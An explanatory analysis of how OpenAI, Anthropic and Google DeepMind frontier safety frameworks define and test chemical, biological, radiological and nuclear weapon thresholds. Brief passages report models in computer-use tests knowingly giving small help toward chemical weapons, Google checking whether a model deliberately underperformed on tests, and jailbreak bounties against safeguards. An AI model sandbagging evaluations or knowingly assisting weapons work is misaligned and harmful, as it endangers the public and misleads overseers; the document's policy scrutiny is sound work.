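Not all specialists who have studied this question agree with OpenAI's grouping. Gupta's team, which included weapons experts from Nemesys Insights, concluded from its results that "each domain must be evaluated independently". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that work on nuclear risk can substitute for work on radiological risk, even temporarily.

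Arms-control experts have concentrated more on who should make these decisions. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 people from universities, governments, national laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar, California, to discuss AI's effects on nuclear and biological weapons. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) explain the thinking behind the meeting in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. Like OpenAI, they accept that AI will affect the two kinds of weapon differently. But they see a problem common to both, which is that AI models are developing much faster than the institutions meant to prevent nuclear war and biological disasters.

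They think AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but that it takes experts on weapons and conflict to judge when it becomes a real security risk. They also note that the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own valuable products. They therefore want a standing forum where developers and outside experts jointly decide which capabilities need closer scrutiny or limits.

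OpenAI's promise to consult US national security officials is a partial step towards this, but OpenAI keeps the decision about the category for itself, and its published framework sets no date or test result that would make it reconsider. A forum of the kind that Herzog and colleagues propose would let outside specialists ask for the missing nuclear and radiological results and say what score would worry them.

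## How did Anthropic's thresholds come to name only chemical and biological weapons?

Anthropic's weapons thresholds covered all four classes until 24 February 2026, when a complete rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect and limited them to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gives no reason in the policy, but it does in a footnote to its *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month and the first under the new policy. There it argues that knowledge can speed up work on chemical and biological weapons much more than work on radiological and nuclear weapons, which depend more on access to materials. By then, Anthropic had been concentrating its tests and safeguards on biological weapons for at least nine months.

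### The weapon classes in each version

In version 1.0, from September 2023, Anthropic sorted whole models into AI Safety Levels and set no separate thresholds for weapons. Level 3 required expert testing for at least extreme CBRN risks and cybersecurity. A year later, in version 2.0, Anthropic introduced Capability Thresholds, one of which covered CBRN weapons. The October 2024 notes on its public page of versions (Anthropic, 2026) describe planned safeguards against the misuse of all four weapon classes.

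In March 2025 Anthropic added a second weapons threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). The existing threshold, now called CBRN-3, covered significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. The new one, CBRN-4, covered substantial help for state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

| Version | In force from | What the weapons thresholds cover |
|---|---|---|
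| 1.0 | September 2023 | No separate thresholds; expert testing at level 3 includes CBRN |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | One threshold for all four classes |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | CBRN-3 and CBRN-4, both for all four classes |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Unchanged |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | One threshold for non-novel and one for novel chemical or biological weapons |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Same classes; new definition for novel weapons |
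| 3.4 | July 2026 | Unchanged |

Even in 2025, some of the detail behind the thresholds covered only biology. In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic defines CBRN-4 as the ability to lift a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state bioweapons team. A model that helped a team of physicists just as much with a nuclear weapon would have met the general wording of CBRN-4 but not this definition. For CBRN-3, Anthropic kept a list of the specific capabilities that worried it but treated the list as sensitive, so the public can't tell how much of it concerned radiological or nuclear weapons.

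### What ASL-3 covered in May 2025

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, but that Anthropic prepared them because it expected a future model might. Under the policy of the time, Anthropic had to treat a model as past a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below that threshold, which it could no longer do for Opus 4.

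Officially, the protections addressed all four weapon classes. In its announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic said the policy's rules on misuse were aimed at "the most dangerous categories of weapons–CBRN". Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the safeguards met the required standard for "CBRN capabilities".

Four months later, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic repeated that the measures covered certain tasks related to all four classes, but added that biological weapons had been "a major initial focus" of both the tests and the safeguards. It gave two reasons for putting biology first. A virus can spread far beyond the original target, unlike weapons with local effects. Cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easily available laboratory equipment have also made materials less of an obstacle,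 so a would-be attacker's lack of knowledge matters more.

The main experiment behind the decision on Opus 4 was also about biology. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists from Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. Anthropic reports these scores:

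| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had set its ASL-3 mark at 2.8 times the internet-only score, or 70 percent. Opus 4 fell short of the mark, and all the participants still made critical errors. But 70 percent lies within the margin Anthropic gives for Opus 4 and well outside the one for Sonnet 4, a weaker model from the same generation. This fits Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution and leave Sonnet 4 under the basic protections, ASL-2.

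Anthropic also built and tested the safeguards mainly around biology. It pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that gets past the safeguards on a range of dangerous questions. On average, more than 100 hackers have taken part each month, but the target is eight questions, all about biology. The results are therefore little evidence of how easily someone could get past the safeguards with a question about nuclear weapons.

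The biological focus also influenced which jailbreaks Anthropic worries about most. Anthropic expects a beginner to need months to make a biological weapon and to ask a model dozens of questions along the way, so it prioritizes jailbreaks that keep working over a long project. It says it is less confident in its safeguards if one short session can provide significant help. Short sessions may be more relevant to an attack that needs a plan and some stolen material but little laboratory work.

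### The reason for the 2026 change

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 with two thresholds for "chemical/biological weapons production". The first keeps most of CBRN-3's wording, including the example of people with undergraduate science degrees, but changes "CBRN weapons" to "chemical and/or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The second covers novel weapons.

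Anthropic promises in the same document to record the differences between versions in a changelog. The entry for version 3.0 describes the update as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an announcement for the reasoning, but it doesn't mention the weapon classes. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for several smaller updates but not for this one, so readers have to compare versions 2.2 and 3.0 themselves to notice that radiological and nuclear weapons were removed.

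Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, did notice the removal. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they point out that the new policy doesn't explain it, and suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

Anthropic gives a different explanation in the footnote to the February Risk Report. It says it used to write "CBRN" but has decided to focus on chemical and biological weapons "for the time being", because it considers them the most relevant to the risk from AI. It calls radiological and nuclear threats "more bottlenecked by access to materials", which is an argument about how much a model can contribute rather than how much damage the weapons can do. Anthropic adds that it is working closely with the US Department of Energy to make sure it is "adequately modelling risks from nuclear weapons".

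The footnote fits Anthropic's general criteria for prioritising threats, set out in an appendix to the same report. Anthropic looks for threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and where AI has a clear role beyond what other technology already makes possible. It gives lower priority to attacks that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless AI is likely to change the pattern. But Anthropic doesn't apply these criteria one by one to radiological and nuclear weapons, so the footnote contains all the reasoning it offers about them.

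### How the reason compares with OpenAI's

OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that materials are a barrier a chatbot can't remove. Anthropic does not add OpenAI's points about secrecy and classified testing. It had less need to, because government specialists had already tested Claude on nuclear questions.

Anthropic's argument is simpler and, for nuclear weapons, probably stronger, because the difficulty of getting materials is a more lasting barrier than secrecy. But it applies better to a terrorist group than to a government that already has nuclear material. Anthropic wrote CBRN-4 with state programmes in mind but does not discuss them in the footnote.

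The argument is much weaker for radiological weapons, as OpenAI's was, because the materials are in everyday civilian use. The study by Gupta and colleagues, which found material uplift only for radiological plans, came out in July 2026, too late for Anthropic to have considered it in February.

As with OpenAI, severity would be a better reason for leaving out radiological weapons, and Williams and Freund guessed that this was Anthropic's reason. Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. This is a higher threshold than OpenAI's, which is thousands of victims, and a dirty bomb would hardly reach it.

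OpenAI gave its reasons in the framework itself and kept nuclear and radiological weapons there as a Research Category. Anthropic once had something similar. Version 2.2 of its policy included a list of capabilities that needed more investigation before Anthropic could set a threshold, with cyber operations as the only entry. Anthropic could have added nuclear and radiological weapons to this list, but it dropped the list in version 3.0, so the policy now has no category for a weapon class that Anthropic is still studying.

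### Did the new wording change what Anthropic does?

The new wording mostly matched what Anthropic was already doing. The February 2026 Risk Report summarises five kinds of evidence on known weapons and seven on novel ones, and all twelve are about biology. Some of this evidence predates the rewrite, including the trial with Opus 4. Anthropic had not repeated that trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, because it now gives ASL-3 protections to any model at least as capable overall as Opus 4. It reserves the expensive trials for weaker models whose status is in doubt. In one passage of the report, Anthropic still describes an attacker seeking help with "a CBRN weapon of concern".

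The new label covers both chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic says in the report that it gives priority to biological threats that could cause a pandemic. It thinks an attacker would need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to notice. It intends to keep examining chemical threats, but none of the twelve kinds of evidence tests a model's knowledge of chemistry. Much like nuclear and radiological weapons in 2025, chemical weapons are now named in the threshold but largely missing from the published tests.

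Anthropic rates the risk from known and novel weapons, rather than rating biological and chemical risk separately. In February it called the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. It rated the risk from novel weapons higher, even though they are harder to make, partly because they could do more damage. Anthropic had also not extended its classifiers to everything that could help with novel weapons, because it feared hindering useful medical and biological research. It relied instead on Opus 4.6 not being capable enough.

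Anthropic's 2026 system cards use the label CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Like the thresholds, the labels leave out radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July 2026, Anthropic also placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, and judged that it added no chemical or biological risk beyond that of Mythos 5.

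Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, kept the same boundary. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the report covers three threats: misaligned AI, automated research, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, has a weapons section headed "Biological and Technically Also Chemical Weapons Production".

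The August report also disclosed a gap in the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had failed to cover these contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it rated the risk in February. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company then raised its risk rating for known weapons, but no higher than "low".

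This episode suggests that when a weapon class falls outside the boundary, Anthropic has no clear duty to disclose lapses in its protections or reassess the risk. Anthropic has to discuss important lapses in the protections it has described in its Risk Reports, and to reconsider the risk in light of them. If its separate classifier for nuclear conversations had failed for eleven months, the policy would not have clearly required Anthropic to tell anyone, and it would have had no nuclear rating to revise.

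The rewrite also removed Anthropic's formal duty to give a model ASL-3 protections solely because it could significantly help a beginner with a dirty bomb. A small Claude model that could do this but was mediocre at biology would have reached CBRN-3 under version 2.2, but would reach neither weapons threshold under version 3.4. The difference is smaller for Anthropic's best models, which already have ASL-3 protections because of their biological abilities. Anthropic protects their weights against theft for any purpose, but it trains their classifiers on particular dangerous uses, which it now derives from threat models about chemical and biological weapons.

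### What still covers nuclear and radiological weapons

Anthropic's Usage Policy, the rules its customers must follow, still bans misuse involving any of the four weapon classes. Anthropic lists this ban among the basic protections for all its models, together with training them to refuse harmful requests. The policy governs users' behaviour and applies however capable a model is, so unlike a threshold, it does not trigger stronger protections for more dangerous models.

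Other measures also address nuclear weapons to some extent. Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration and says its work with the Department of Energy is continuing. The policy's threshold for automated research also mentions weapons development, without specifying which weapons, as a field where very fast progress could threaten international security. But Anthropic says that for now it tests only for the automation of AI research, so a model could become very good at nuclear engineering without affecting the result. Separate documents cover legal requirements that go beyond the policy.

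Outsiders cannot easily tell how often people try to misuse Claude for these weapons. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, which include biological misuse and the development of conventional weapons, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic may have found no such cases, or none it wanted to publish.

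Of the four classes of weapon, Anthropic has the least protection against radiological ones. Its published work with the government is about nuclear weapons, and in the footnote it promises better modelling only of nuclear risk. Protection against radiological weapons therefore comes mainly from the Usage Policy and the model's general training to refuse.

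## How does Google DeepMind keep all four weapon classes in one threshold?

Google DeepMind began with a threshold for biological weapons only. It added the other three classes in February 2025, two months before OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to research status and a year before Anthropic dropped them. Google can cover all four with one threshold because it defines the threshold by the harm an attack would cause and hardly mentions the weapon. But the definition depends on "reference scenarios" that the framework doesn't describe, so outsiders can't tell how much weight each class gets.

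### From biology to all four classes

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (May 2024), covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Under biosecurity, Google DeepMind set one Critical Capability Level for helping non-experts develop known biological threats and another for helping experts develop new ones. It argued that non-experts could not develop many biological threats because they lacked knowledge that a language model could supply.

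In 2024, Google listed chemical, radiological and nuclear risks only under future work, as candidates for inclusion. It said its model evaluations already covered all three, but it had no threshold that would have obliged it to act on the results.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (4 February 2025) replaced the two biological levels, including the separate one for experts, with a single level for all four weapon classes. A model reaches this level if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" (procedures with both legitimate and harmful uses), enough to make that actor much more able to cause a "mass casualty event".

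The category now covered four classes, but this wording still suited laboratory work. Written procedures help a great deal in growing an organism or synthesising a chemical, but much less when the main obstacle is getting radioactive or fissile material.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0*, published on 22 September 2025, removed the reference to protocols. Since that version, the critical level has applied to any model that gives attackers with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios" that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that the company sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance.

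The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), kept that wording and added the lower Tracked Capability Level. Google published it on 17 April 2026, less than two months after Anthropic's narrower policy took effect.

Google has said little about why all four classes belong together. In version 2.0 it based its choice of domains on "early research" into where severe harm was most likely to arise, and it repeats this in version 3.1. That is a reason for having a weapons domain, but it doesn't address the argument about materials that OpenAI and Anthropic both use to set nuclear weapons apart.

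### What "expected harm" leaves open

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raises the yearly chance of a biological attack that would kill 100,000 people by 1 in 10,000, it adds ten expected deaths a year. Raising the yearly chance of a radiological attack that would kill 20 people by 1 in 2 also adds ten.

Google's framework can be read as requiring either that the attack be severe or that the expected total harm be severe. If the attack must be severe, the biological case might reach the critical level and the radiological one would not. If the expected total must be severe, ten deaths a year is probably too few in both cases. Google, unlike OpenAI, also puts no number on "severe".

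Google could also add up the expected harm from all four classes or compare each class with the threshold separately. Adding them up would give Google a reason to combine the classes, since several modest increases in expected harm could together amount to a severe one. But nothing in the framework indicates that Google adds them up.

### Reference scenarios

Google uses the term "reference scenarios" in both the critical and tracked levels for these weapons, but doesn't define it in the glossary it added in version 3.1. Elsewhere in the framework, Google writes that it has developed "specific scenarios" for each of its risk domains, and that its tests target the threats and scenarios it has identified through threat modelling. A reference scenario is therefore probably a detailed description of an attack, including the attacker, weapon and goal, that Google can use to judge how much a model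 would help.

The framework doesn't give the number of scenarios, the weapons in them or the casualties they assume. It's also unclear whether uplift in one scenario is enough to reach the threshold. The published threshold would read the same whether Google had eight biological scenarios, one chemical, one radiological and no nuclear ones, or three for each class.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed scenario could give an attacker ideas. But publishing the number of scenarios for each weapon class would reveal very little, and it would let outsiders notice changes. When Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds, Williams and Freund could see this by comparing two public documents. Google could retire its last nuclear scenario without changing the text of its framework.

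Google's threshold may already limit how much nuclear weapons matter, because it concerns attackers with low to medium resources, most of whom could not get fissile material. They could still try to steal or smuggle it, so the threshold does cover some nuclear risk. But it seems to leave out states that already have the material, even though those states could gain the most from a model's technical help.

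### The lower level

A model reaches the Tracked Capability Level if its help to the same kinds of attacker creates a material risk of attacks that cause "significant but not severe harm". Flynn and colleagues describe the new level as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. Google has set tracked levels for these weapons and for the risk of AI systems undermining human control, but not for cyberattacks or manipulation.

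The two levels for weapons lead to different amounts of work:

| | Critical Capability Level | Tracked Capability Level |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Severe | Significant but not severe |
| Early warning tests | Yes | Yes |
| Alert threshold set below the level | Yes | None promised |
| Before external release | Assessment of the remaining risk, plus a safety case | Assessment of the remaining risk |
| Recommended security for the model's weights | Security Level 2+ | None specified |
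| Telling the authorities | Google aims to do so if the risk is material and unmitigated | No commitment |

A safety case is a structured, checkable argument that the protections have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Security Level 2+ takes the second level of a scale from RAND, a US research organisation, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, describes this as a commitment to a higher standard, but Google can also accept a lower level of security that it judges adequate, such as one that matches what other companies apply to similar models.

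The lower, tracked level probably suits most chemical and radiological attacks better than the critical level. This is an inference, since Google doesn't assign weapon classes to levels. The sarin attack in Tokyo and the radiation accident in Goiânia were both serious, but far less harmful than a pandemic or a nuclear explosion would be. A biological attack with an organism that doesn't spread between people could also fall under the tracked level.

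If the inference is right, the lower level filled a gap that Google itself had created. The "mass casualty event" in version 2.0 could have included an attack like the one in Tokyo, which injured thousands. When Google switched to "severe scale" in September 2025, it may have raised the threshold above such attacks, leaving them without one until April 2026.

The lower level matters in practice for radiological weapons. A model that gave beginners the kind of radiological uplift that Gupta and colleagues measured, but was poor at everything else, would cross no threshold at OpenAI or Anthropic. At Google it might well reach the tracked level, and Google would then have to assess its protections and find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model publicly.

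### What Google tests

In version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models whenever the effective computing power behind them had grown sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It now fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it to outsiders. Later versions of the model need another full assessment only if they have become capable enough to undermine Google's earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google judges this by looking at general performance, and may also run lighter versions of its weapons tests.

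When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. The plan is usually to strengthen protections. But if Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may instead move the alert threshold.

Google DeepMind publishes the test results in safety reports on individual models and summarises them in shorter model cards. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the weapons domain as "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information risks". The word "information" fits what a chatbot can offer, and it also points to a limit of the tests, which can measure the information a model provides much more easily than what an attacker could do with it.

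Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about twelve pages on the four weapon classes. Google assesses the model separately against the critical and tracked levels, adds "static evaluations" (fixed sets of questions) and reports on independent outside testing. It also considers whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. The critical-level assessment takes up about five pages. The tracked-level assessment takes up about one, making it one of the shortest parts of the report. If radiological and most chemical attacks belong under the tracked level, this is the part that matters most for them.

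The headings in this part of the report follow the two levels and the types of test, not the four weapon classes. Only a later chapter on safeguards separates the classes. In that chapter, Google checks how well its protections cover all four together, but the section on resistance to jailbreaks is headed "Chemical & Biological Harm". This suggests that Google, like Anthropic, concentrates its hardest safeguard tests on a narrower set of weapons than its general rules cover.

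In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that no model had reached a critical level. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, she based this on evaluations that Google runs throughout development, and said the company would not launch a model at that level without appropriate protections. A model could still have reached an alert threshold or the tracked level, because both are lower.

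King's assurance also came before Argon's October report and Gemini 4 Carbon, so it can't be applied to either. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced Carbon on 28 October as Google's strongest model and stressed its skill in cybersecurity and long tasks. Neither skill is a measure of how much the model could help someone make or use a weapon.

King was speaking at the launch of a programme to help governments and researchers prevent and respond to biological threats. The programme gives trusted researchers wider access to Google's models, and Axios reports that Google treats this access as a "low-risk" restricted release. The framework lets Google skip the full assessment for such releases if its internal reviewers judge that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had passed a threshold. Some outsiders may therefore use a new model before Google has determined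 which levels the model has reached.

### Is one broad threshold better?

Google's approach is easier to adapt to new evidence. After Gupta's team found material uplift for radiological attacks, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to amend their frameworks before such a finding could trigger a threshold. Google needed only a suitable radiological scenario, which it could add if it didn't already have one. It doesn't have to predict which weapon class AI will affect most, because its threshold covers all four.

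The single threshold is weakest when Google concludes that a model has not reached it, because Google then has to rule out all four weapon classes, while strong evidence about one is enough to show that a model has crossed it. Biology is comparatively easy to test because question sets and human expert scores already exist, but a thorough nuclear test needs a government partner. A verdict of "not reached" could therefore rest on excellent evidence about biology and very thin evidence about nuclear weapons. OpenAI's old combined ratings had the same problem.

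A shared threshold can also be crossed only once. Suppose a future Gemini model reaches the critical level because of its skill in biology, and Google builds protections against biological misuse. If the next model is just as good at biology but far better at helping with radiological attacks, it crosses no new threshold. Google might still notice the improvement and revise its safety case, but no separate threshold would require it to.

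Google could fix much of this without splitting the threshold. It could keep the common standard of harm and publish a verdict for each weapon class, with a note on how strong the evidence is. Readers could then see that "not reached" is based on a controlled study for biology but a short quiz for nuclear weapons. This would also meet the demand by Gupta's team for an independent evaluation of each class.

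## Should chemical and biological weapons share a threshold?

All three companies group chemical and biological weapons together. This makes sense for known weapons, because both classes call for similar skills and protections. It works less well for the most extreme weapons, since only a biological weapon could plausibly do as much damage as a pandemic. Grouping them also makes it easy to overlook how little the companies publish about chemistry.

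### What the two classes have in common

OpenAI defines its biological and chemical category as a model's ability to speed up and widen access to research and "skill-building" in both fields, including help with laboratory work. A beginner in either field has to follow a procedure, notice when it has gone wrong and work out why, so a model that is good at diagnosing failed experiments might help in both. Neither biological nor chemical weapons need fissile material, so lack of knowledge is a larger share of what holds an attacker back than it is for nuclear weapons.

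The boundary between chemical and biological weapons is also blurred. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, falls under both the treaty banning chemical weapons and the one banning biological weapons. A company with separate thresholds would have to decide which one covers such toxins. Gupta and colleagues counted them as biological in their study for Amazon, but gave the chemical and biological groups the same sequence of steps to plan. The radiological and nuclear groups each got a different sequence.

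Many customers, such as drug companies, need access to both biology and chemistry, and a filter that blocks weapons questions will sometimes interfere with their work. Anthropic therefore exempts vetted users from its classifiers, and one large life sciences company may use up to 10,000 of these exemptions, according to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Vetting the same scientists separately for each class of weapon would add work and probably wouldn't improve safety much.

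### How far apart the worst cases are

The worst biological attack could do far more harm than the worst chemical attack because some diseases spread from person to person. If every patient infects two more, a single case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. The attacker doesn't have to do anything more to cause these cases, although immunity and changes in behaviour eventually slow the spread. To double the harm from a chemical, an attacker has to release roughly twice as much or reach twice as many people.

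Past events give an idea of the scale:

| Event | Type | Deaths | Others injured or ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1914–18 | Chemical, many attacks by armies | About 90,000 | More than 1 million |
| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Chemical, attack by a state | Up to 5,000 | Thousands |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Chemical, attack by a cult | More than a dozen | Thousands |
| Oregon restaurants, 1984 | Biological, attack by a cult | None | 751 |
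| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Biological | 5 | 17 |
| COVID-19 | Pandemic, for comparison | 7–13 million | Hundreds of millions |

The chemical attacks in the table killed far more people than the biological ones, so the belief that biology is more dangerous is based mainly on pandemics, including COVID-19. The table gives the range of excess deaths that Anthropic quotes for COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledges that terrorist attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare and have caused limited casualties.

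Gupta's study also suggests that a chemical attack may be easier to carry out. Experts estimated that the chemical plans made with the model's help had, on average, at least an 11 percent chance of reaching the goal of 100 casualties, compared with 2.6 percent for the biological plans. A shared threshold thus has to cover both chemical attacks, whose scale is limited, and biological attacks, which are less likely but could be vastly larger.

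OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, which can cover both chemical and biological attacks. The attack on Halabja would meet this definition, although Iraq used its air force to carry it out. The Tokyo attack would probably fall short, because most of the thousands who sought treatment were not gravely injured. Chemical terrorism is therefore near the bottom of the range of harm that concerns OpenAI, and a pandemic is much higher in that range.

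### Could a chemical weapon match COVID-19?

Anthropic sets a much higher bar for novel weapons. Its threshold names both chemical and biological weapons, but a footnote limits it to weapons that could cause events with "consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". This bar is somewhat lower than the one in the February Risk Report, which described damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, but it is still too high for almost any chemical weapon to meet.

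It would take 1,400 attacks as deadly as the one on Halabja to kill 7 million people, the lower estimate of deaths from COVID-19. All the chemical attacks of the First World War together killed about one-eightieth of that number. The economic comparison is no closer. Anthropic cites an estimate of $13.8 trillion in output lost to COVID-19 by 2024.

A newly designed poison could kill in smaller doses than any known one, but the attacker would still have to deliver it to every victim. Killing millions would require production and delivery on the scale of a major war. A programme with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, Anthropic's example of the kind of team it has in mind, could hardly manage that.

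The word "chemical" therefore has almost no practical effect in this threshold. Suppose a model helped a skilled team design a new poison that could kill 5,000 people, but gave beginners no significant help with known weapons. That model would reach neither of Anthropic's weapons thresholds.

OpenAI's Critical threshold can more easily include chemical threats. It covers any "highly dangerous novel threat vector" that a model enables an expert to develop, which could be a chemical. But OpenAI's example is a new biological agent, the risk it describes is millions of deaths, and one response it recommends is contributing to pandemic preparedness. The other criterion for Critical covers only biological threats, so a model that ran an automated laboratory and produced a known chemical weapon by itself would not qualify.

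### How biology stands for both

In a footnote, OpenAI justifies using biological tests as indicators for the whole category on the grounds that biological threats could be more severe. That is a good reason to test biology first, but it doesn't show that a model's biology score indicates how good it is at chemistry, and the footnote offers no evidence that it does. Under this rule, OpenAI can decide whether a model has reached High for chemical weapons without testing it on chemistry.

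OpenAI has also described the threshold as if it covered only biology. When it launched ChatGPT agent, it treated the product as High in the "Biological and Chemical domain", but then gave its "defined threshold for High capability" as meaningful help to a novice in creating "severe biological harm". The framework's definition also includes chemical threats.

Anthropic went further in its advice to governments. Its *Advanced AI Framework*, from June 2026, proposes that the law require developers to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic chose risks it considers severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Chemical weapons are not on the list, although the company's own policy named them at the time and still does.

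### What developers publish about chemistry

Anthropic has published some chemical results, but they come from very few people. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a panel of specialists who worked out catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model without safeguards. They then rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist (a 3 on this scale), and a third gave it 0. The median rating from the biology experts was 2.

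With only three chemistry ratings, one sceptical or enthusiastic expert can change the overall result. The experts may have tried different tasks or had different expectations, so the spread doesn't show whether the model is strong or weak in chemistry. A larger panel or a standard set of questions would help, but all of Anthropic's automated weapons tests for Mythos 5.1 are biological. They cover virology, DNA synthesis, RNA design and the properties of viral shells. The RNA task, from May 2026, was the newest automated test for novel weapons that MCNAIR knew of when it published an outside review of Anthropic's findings on the model.

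Anthropic does test organic chemistry in the same system card, but as a useful skill, in the chapter on general capabilities. It reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life sciences benchmarks, including organic chemistry. A sharp rise in scores on that test could be a reason to examine chemical weapons risk more closely, but Anthropic doesn't use the test in its weapons assessment.

Other developers test chemistry separately. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes two multiple-choice tests from a public benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), with 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Nova 2.0 Lite's scores were typical of frontier models. Amazon also wrote prompts about 105 dangerous, safe or contested chemicals to check whether the model refuses the right requests. It judged that Nova 2.0 Lite handled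 dangerous requests more safely than an earlier model.

Even where chemical and biological weapons get separate sections, the evidence on biological weapons is usually better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) assesses biological weapons risk using tests of knowledge, independent task completion and refusals, along with a trial with human participants. For chemical weapons, it uses the WMDP chemistry questions, and warns that a high score on these does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make or use a weapon.

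Outside reviewers often combine the two classes as well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against a reporting standard called STREAM, which uses the single label "ChemBio". A reader could easily take that label to mean that a company has tested both fields equally.

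### Do the safeguards cover chemistry?

The companies' safeguards cover chemistry more fully than their capability tests do. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, it said requests related to "biology and chemistry" would trigger its classifiers. The company also pays outside firms to search the dark web for jailbreaks relevant to chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against both, and Google DeepMind tests its models' resistance to jailbreaks for chemical and biological harm together.

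It is harder to tell how well these safeguards work for chemistry. Anthropic's standing reward for jailbreaks uses only biological questions. In August 2026, Anthropic explained that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because dangerous biology work can look like ordinary research. That gave biology a wide safety margin, but the explanation does not cover chemistry.

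Anthropic's response to its lapse with contractors had the same bias toward biology. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had another Claude model search the messages of the roughly 50,000 people involved for harmful biological content, and that staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the flagged conversations they read. That search might have missed a contractor who asked about chemical weapons.

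In one of the few published findings specific to chemistry, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in tests where they operated a computer. Anthropic disclosed this in a report on sabotage by AI models, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). The finding concerns the models' willingness to help, so it doesn't show whether the help would have made a difference to an attacker.

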